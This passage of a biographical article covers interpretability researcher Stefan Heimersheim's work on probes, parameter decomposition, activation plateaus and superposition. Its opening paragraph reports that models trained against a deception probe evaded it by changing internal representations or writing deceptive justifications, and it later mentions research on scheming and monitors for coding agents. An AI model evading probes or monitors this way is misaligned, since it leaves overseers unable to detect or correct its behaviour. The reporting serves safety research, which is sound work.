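Later work that he co-authored dealt with two practical problems, which FAR.AI's page *Stefan Heimersheim* summarises. One is that real examples of misbehaviour may be rare. A study from September 2025 found that a large supply of harmless examples lets a probe learn more from a handful of harmful ones. The other is that a model might learn to evade a probe if developers use it during training. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (February 2026) tested this in a realistic coding environment and found that some models evaded the probe by changing their internal representations, and others by writing deceptive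 text with justifications that got past it. Penalising the model for triggering the probe and for drifting far from its original predictions suppressed both forms of evasion if the second penalty was strong enough. Probes can therefore be useful in training as well as in monitoring, but a model may learn to evade one if developers train against it carelessly.

### Splitting a network's weights into mechanisms

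Probes test for a property that a researcher has chosen in advance. The team still had the more ambitious aim of breaking a network down into its own parts without deciding beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders were the usual tool for this, but Apollo Research pointed out that finding features in the activations does not explain how the network's parameters compute them.

A donor had meanwhile commissioned Apollo to propose a programme to support the whole field. To prepare, Sharkey organised the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which has 29 authors, including Heimersheim, Nanda and researchers from several other organisations. Apollo hoped to become a centre for improving and criticising interpretability methods outside the large AI companies, whose interests shaped much of the research.

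*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the team's own proposal, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD splits a network's parameters into components. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, APD treats those weights as one component. The network needs that component when the fact is relevant, and removing it at other times should make no difference. This applies the earlier idea of degeneracy to one input at a time.

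The method starts with a set of components, each as large as the full list of parameters, and trains them towards three goals:

1. The components must add up to the original parameters.
2. On any one input, a few components must be enough to reproduce the network's output. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for that input, keeps only the most important ones, and trains those to match the full network.
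3. Each active component must be simple. APD penalises weight matrices of high rank, which roughly means matrices that read from and write to many independent directions.

This time the team used only toy models whose mechanisms it believed it knew. The first compresses five inputs into two dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them, so it must store its features in superposition. Each column of its weight matrix handles one input. Standard ways to split a matrix could find at most two parts, but APD found all five. In a larger version, with 40 inputs and 10 dimensions, the components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (a similarity of 0.996, where 1 is perfect) but were about 6% too short.

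The second model computes a simple function of each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function. Removing half of the components barely changed the output if the team kept the ones needed for the current input, but the error rose sharply if it removed them. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this was more common in a third model that spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

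Braun and colleagues presented APD as suitable only for toy models. It often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer, and in the worst case the number of values it needs grows with the square of the model's parameter count. For GPT-2 Small, that would be more than 10,000 trillion values, though the team expected more efficient versions to avoid this.

### Heimersheim's doubt about adding up the weights

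Heimersheim ran many of these experiments with Braun. He and Mendel also had the job of challenging the core idea, that directions in parameter space correspond to separate computations even in networks that use superposition. Heimersheim has remained unsure about this idea. He worries about the assumption that the weights are a sum of components that can each do their job without the others, which he calls weight linearity.

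He illustrates the problem with a small matrix, M, that has 5 in both diagonal positions and 0 elsewhere. It multiplies any two-dimensional vector by 5. Suppose that the network stores three features in this space, along directions 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

It seems natural to give each feature its own component of rank one. To multiply its own feature by 5, each component must be 5vvᵀ, where v is the direction of the feature. The three components are:

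| Component | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 5v₁v₁ᵀ | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 5v₂v₂ᵀ | 1.25, −2.165 | −2.165, 3.75 |
| 5v₃v₃ᵀ | 1.25, 2.165 | 2.165, 3.75 |
| Sum | 7.5, 0 | 0, 7.5 |

The features overlap, so the components interfere with one another, and their sum has 7.5 on the diagonal where M has 5. Shrinking every component by a third would fix the sum, but each component alone would then multiply its feature by only 3.33 instead of 5.

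APD would treat M as a single component, and Heimersheim agrees with that answer, so this example does not refute APD. Bushnaq pointed out to him that a two-dimensional space could hold an enormous number of feature directions, and listing a separate component for each would take far more information than the four numbers in M. The example does show that a network can have several features without a separate part of its weights for each.

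Heimersheim is more concerned about neurons that several computations share. For example, a neuron might output the sum of two inputs minus 1, or zero if that is negative. With both inputs at 1, it outputs 1. Removing the weight on either input makes it output 0, so neither weight produces half of the output by itself. Ordinary neurons routinely combine inputs this way, and he thinks a network's weights would have to be quite special for its components to work independently.

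In theory, however, a network could run many small circuits in superposition with weights that add up as APD requires, as Bushnaq and Mendel have described. But Heimersheim knows of no trained network that has been shown to work like this. He finds the successful toy examples unsatisfying because each weight in them clearly belongs to one component. He and others found that the model with 100 functions and 50 neurons, which had seemed a harder test, was probably not doing computation in superposition. Its apparent success came from an unintended mixing of the training targets.

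The method has nevertheless become more practical. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more scalable version. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader raised an objection close to Heimersheim's: if a layer applies a linear transformation to many overlapping features, the method just returns the whole transformation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) moved on to a small language model, including its attention layers, which sparse autoencoders had struggled with. Its announcement described the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey warned in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that decomposing a large model would take vast computing power, and proposed extracting only the components that handle chosen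 inputs.

### The team after 2025

Several members of the team left Apollo in 2025. By June, Sharkey, Bushnaq and Braun were at Goodfire, an interpretability company, where they continued the work on parameter decomposition. MATS's page on Sharkey lists him as a principal investigator there. Heimersheim still listed Apollo as his affiliation on the LayerNorm paper in July 2025, before he moved to FAR.AI.

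Apollo has since turned to other work, and its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) mentions no interpretability research. The update describes one team that studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals of its own, and whether future training methods will make it more likely. A second team builds monitors for AI coding agents, including a commercial product called Watcher, and a third works on government policy. In September 2026 Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse.

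## Mentoring, FAR.AI and Google DeepMind, 2024–2026

After Apollo, Heimersheim was a member of technical staff at FAR.AI until February 2026. FAR.AI now lists him as holding the same title at Google DeepMind, but does not name his team. He helped organise the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. Besides the work on probes and LayerNorm, his FAR.AI papers include *Concept Influence* (February 2026), which presents a faster way to find the training data behind a model's unwanted behaviour.

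### Mentoring

Much of his research since 2024 has come from mentoring. That year he worked with a team at LASR Labs, a London programme for AI safety researchers. The team included Jett Janiak, who had worked with him on the docstring circuit. In 2025 he worked with Matthew Shinkle, a fellow of the PIBBSS summer research programme. He then mentored Francisco Ferreira da Silva of Pivotal Research, and they co-authored three publications in 2026.

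Heimersheim offered two projects in Pivotal Research's summer 2026 fellowship. Pivotal planned for about 25 fellows to spend nine weeks in London and meet their mentors weekly, with up to six more months of funding for strong projects. Heimersheim expected most applicants to know transformers and to have spent more than 40 hours on related projects. He also encouraged researchers and engineers from other fields, such as a neuroscience postdoc, to apply even if they had little interpretability experience.

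Heimersheim has published many project ideas for others to take up. He co-wrote a list of more than 45 with his Apollo colleagues in July 2024, and later posted his own lists, sorted by project size. One idea was to train a small network that computes in superposition, and another was to explain why a model's output barely changes when its activations shift slightly. He later worked on both with mentees.

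He advises leading a paper with the result that is easiest to explain. As a doctoral student he tried to fit all his data into his plots, and he has seen mentees do the same. He thinks simple measures also make cherry-picking harder, because a convoluted measure makes him wonder whether the obvious one failed.

### Stable regions and activation plateaus

The research on small changes to activations started from a theory about how networks compute in superposition. Features in superposition overlap, so each active feature also produces a faint false signal along the others. In 2024 Hänni, Mendel, Vaintrob and Chan argued that a network computing this way has to suppress the false signals and keep the real ones. Such a network should respond little to most small changes in its activations, but more to changes along a feature's direction.

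This suggested that features could be found by pushing an activation in some direction and measuring how strongly the model responds. The method needs only an ordinary input, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from a dataset, so the autoencoder's directions may reflect the data more than the model.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what happens between two real activations. They took two prompts that differed only in the last word and saved the activation at that word, A or B, after the first layer. They then moved A towards B in small steps, with α running from 0 to 1, and measured how far the model's final activations shifted:

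d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F stands for the rest of the model. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text ending in "in". The output hardly changed at first, jumped partway along, and then levelled off. With a sentence ending in "mist" or "dust", it changed at a steady rate. Janiak and his co-authors concluded that activation space contains large stable regions, within which the model makes similar predictions, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region.

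On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Untrained models showed almost no jump. The team saw similar behaviour in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma. Janiak later suggested that during training, predictions within a region become more alike, perhaps through error correction, and regions split as the model learns finer distinctions.

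The same group also built artificial activations by adding up directions from a sparse autoencoder. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that these had no plateaus (flat stretches where the output barely changes) like those around real activations. The sums therefore lacked some property of real activations that affects the model's output.

In a July 2024 post on their first results, Heimersheim and Jake Mendel reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to a push towards another real activation than to a random push. Lee (2024), whom Heimersheim advised, found that the random pushes were a flawed comparison because the method subtracted the original activation when calculating their direction. Heimersheim added a note to the post saying he was now less confident in the result.

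In *Activation Plateaus* (October 2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter, and the jump between them sharper, with each layer the altered activation passed through. Holding the output of the MLP layers fixed removed the plateaus completely, while doing the same for the attention layers made little difference. A version of the model without LayerNorm behaved almost the same as the original. They attributed the jump to a point between the two prompts where each MLP layer is unusually sensitive to its input. This sensitivity compounds from layer to layer, so a gradual change near the start of the model becomes a sudden one by the end.

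Plateaus alone are weak evidence about superposition. Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the error-correction theory, pointed out that any model that behaves correctly should tolerate small variations in its input. Evidence for the theory would have to show that models treat feature directions differently from other directions.

### Testing for preferred directions

Nobody has a list of a language model's real features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used likely candidates, which they called contrastive directions. For example, they made a direction for language by taking thirty prompts in English and the same thirty in Mandarin, then subtracting one set's average activation from the other's.

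Their first test, *Finding features in Transformers*, appeared in March 2026 and covered Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They rotated activations towards each direction at an early layer, keeping their length constant, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. Directions for language, programming language and gender had an effect at much smaller angles than random directions did. In Qwen, the response to the Mandarin direction peaked at about 20 degrees, and around that angle about 80% of the model's output was in Mandarin. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random ones.

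For their second test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared pure directions with mixtures of two. They measured how far they had to push along each direction, alone and in combination, before the response crossed a threshold. They then fitted the results to

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

where a and b are the amounts of the two directions in the mixture, each as a fraction of the amount needed when pushing along that direction alone. An exponent p of 2 means that only the overall size of the push matters, so the model has no preference for the pure directions. With a larger p, mixtures need a bigger push. For an even mixture of two equally effective directions, the push must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. That is no increase at p = 2, about 5% at p = 2.3, and 41% in the limit of very large p.

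The theory requires p to be above 2. Superposition requires a model to favour more directions than its activation space has dimensions, which is impossible when p is exactly 2. The results for Gemma 2-9B were as follows.

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Most active sparse autoencoder directions | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
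| MELBO (chosen for a large effect on later layers) | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| Directions in which activations vary most (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The preference is small but consistent. Contrastive directions gave values of p above 2 in five other models, and p fell steadily to 2 as the pair rotated the directions towards random ones. The measured preference may be an underestimate, since the candidates are unlikely to match the model's features exactly. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for moderately misaligned directions. But the toy model had only two layers and differed from a language model in other ways, so the pair put little weight on its exact values.

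The result for sparse autoencoders need not contradict the one from March, because the two tests measured different things. The March test measured how small a push gets a response. The later test compared each direction only with its own mixtures, so a direction can need a large push and still have a p above 2. The later test also used only the autoencoder's most active directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could not rule out other explanations. Models may have learned to be robust, or they may pull unusual activations back towards familiar ones without treating individual features specially.

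They had hoped to find new features by searching for directions with a high p, but early attempts failed. Heimersheim acknowledges that brute-force optimisation finds "pathological directions", which have a high p but do not behave like features. A p above 2 may be necessary for a feature, but it is not sufficient.

At Neel Nanda's suggestion, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later applied the test to J-lens, a technique from Anthropic that assigns each word a direction in activation space. Qwen3.6-27B did not favour the J-lens directions for the 200 Chinese words they tried, though it did favour contrastive directions. Because J-lens otherwise seems to work well, the result lowered their trust in both J-lens and their own test.

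### Compressed computation: a changed result

The theory behind these tests assumes that networks can learn to compute in superposition, but there were hardly any trained examples to study. One candidate was the toy model from Apollo's work on parameter decomposition, which had 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. Each function was a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Fifty neurons can compute 50 of these functions perfectly and ignore the rest, so a network has to beat that solution to show it uses superposition.

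The toy model did beat it, but probably because of the mixed training targets that Heimersheim found in 2025 with Bhagat, Molas-Medina and Giglemiani. A connection that carried the input around the neurons had changed the target from ReLU(x) to

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that mixes each input into the targets for the others. Removing the connection left a network that computed half of the functions and neglected the others.

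In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then replaced the usual training loss, which averages the squares of the errors, with one that averages their fourth powers. Suppose one network gets half of its outputs exactly right and misses the other half by 1, while a second misses every output by 0.7. Their squared losses are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49, but their fourth-power losses are 0.50 and 0.24, so training with fourth powers strongly favours the network that spreads its errors.

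With this loss, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. The best solution without superposition had a loss about 26 times higher. Every reported exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of network.

They also worked out how the network does it. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which they call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights roughly reverse the input weights, so the set of active neurons identifies the input. To check this, the pair moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, and the strongest output was always the second input's. Because codewords overlap, some signal leaks into the wrong outputs, which the network limits by keeping its outputs slightly too low.

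A network rebuilt from hand-designed codewords and three adjustable numbers had a loss about 12% higher than the trained network's. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could not fully explain the remaining differences in the weights.

The two results are compatible because the first concerned networks trained with the squared loss. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) states without qualification that the new network computes in superposition. But the network has a single layer of neurons, and language models train on a different loss, so the result shows only that training can produce computation in superposition. The pair now plan to use the network to test parameter decomposition, the original purpose of the toy model.

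### True features and practical work

Heimersheim thinks mechanistic interpretability should look for a model's "true features", the ones it actually computes with. He thinks that if researchers could list all the features active at a given moment, and had good theoretical reasons to trust the list, they would be close enough to mind-reading to be substantially confident that a model is aligned.

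In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq disputes part of the view behind this, arguing that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations. A LessWrong user named Daniel made a similar objection to Heimersheim, and added that a finished model may contain leftovers from earlier in training, so researchers should study how its structure develops. Heimersheim replied that Daniel's first point is mostly an argument against methods that depend on a dataset. He agreed that no network will be "clean", said nobody yet knows how much this matters, and supported work on both finished models and training.

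Heimersheim expects methods that rely on human concepts to fail on later models that use concepts unfamiliar to people, even if the methods work on today's models. Unsupervised methods rely instead on mathematical properties of the network, such as especially high sensitivity along feature directions. If those properties hold from GPT-2 to GPT-5, he sees no reason for them to fail just as the concepts become unfamiliar.

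He also questions the view that fundamental research is a poor choice if AI progress is fast. If AI systems automate research, they could do decades of work in months or years, so slow research directions might still produce results in time.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, his current employer, has instead turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, because it was disappointed by the progress and most existing techniques work poorly on large models, long chains of reasoning and AI agents. The team recommends measuring progress on concrete tasks, such as finding the hidden goal of a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to behave in an odd or unwanted way.

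Heimersheim worked with another LASR Labs team on *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026), which bears on that recommendation. They built 61 such models and found that how easily interpretability methods uncovered the planted behaviour depended strongly on how the team had trained each model. In August 2026 Heimersheim also co-wrote a post reporting that activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, do significantly worse without a safe base model.

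### Sparse autoencoders and neurons

Heimersheim has long been sceptical of sparse autoencoders. They can reconstruct activations well from a few directions, which he once took as fairly solid evidence that activations are sums of features. To check, he tried k-means clustering, which groups activations and replaces each one with its group's average. K-means does not add features together, so if it reconstructed activations equally well, good reconstruction would be weak evidence for superposition.

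His first comparison was wrong. Josh Engels could not reproduce the numbers and traced the problem to how Heimersheim had calculated explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that a method captures. Adam Karvonen also pointed out errors. Heimersheim corrected the post and explained that he had compared figures that used different definitions. One divides the total error by the total variance, while the other calculates this ratio for each activation and averages the results, which gives more weight to activations close to the mean.

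After the correction, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. Heimersheim concluded that the result was not evidence for or against sparse autoencoders.

He is also unconvinced that researchers can do without such tools and just read individual neurons. Nick Cammarata argued for a version of this view in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Heimersheim welcomed its finding that some neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things, such as cars and dogs, may detect something they share, such as a V shape. One reader replied that this depends on which categories people already treat as single concepts.

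Heimersheim's main objection is that language models seem to perform more separate computations than they have neurons. GPT-2 has memorised far more facts about people called Michael than it can represent at once when it processes the name. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport" to retrieve "basketball". He thinks most memorisation of this kind is probably computation in superposition. He gives little weight to experiments that found no superposition after shrinking a layer to ten neurons, because superposition works well only with many neurons.

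He also worries that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of what it does. He was waiting for Cammarata's technical paper, which he said might change his mind, but he thought the interpretability community "vastly overestimates the state of the field".
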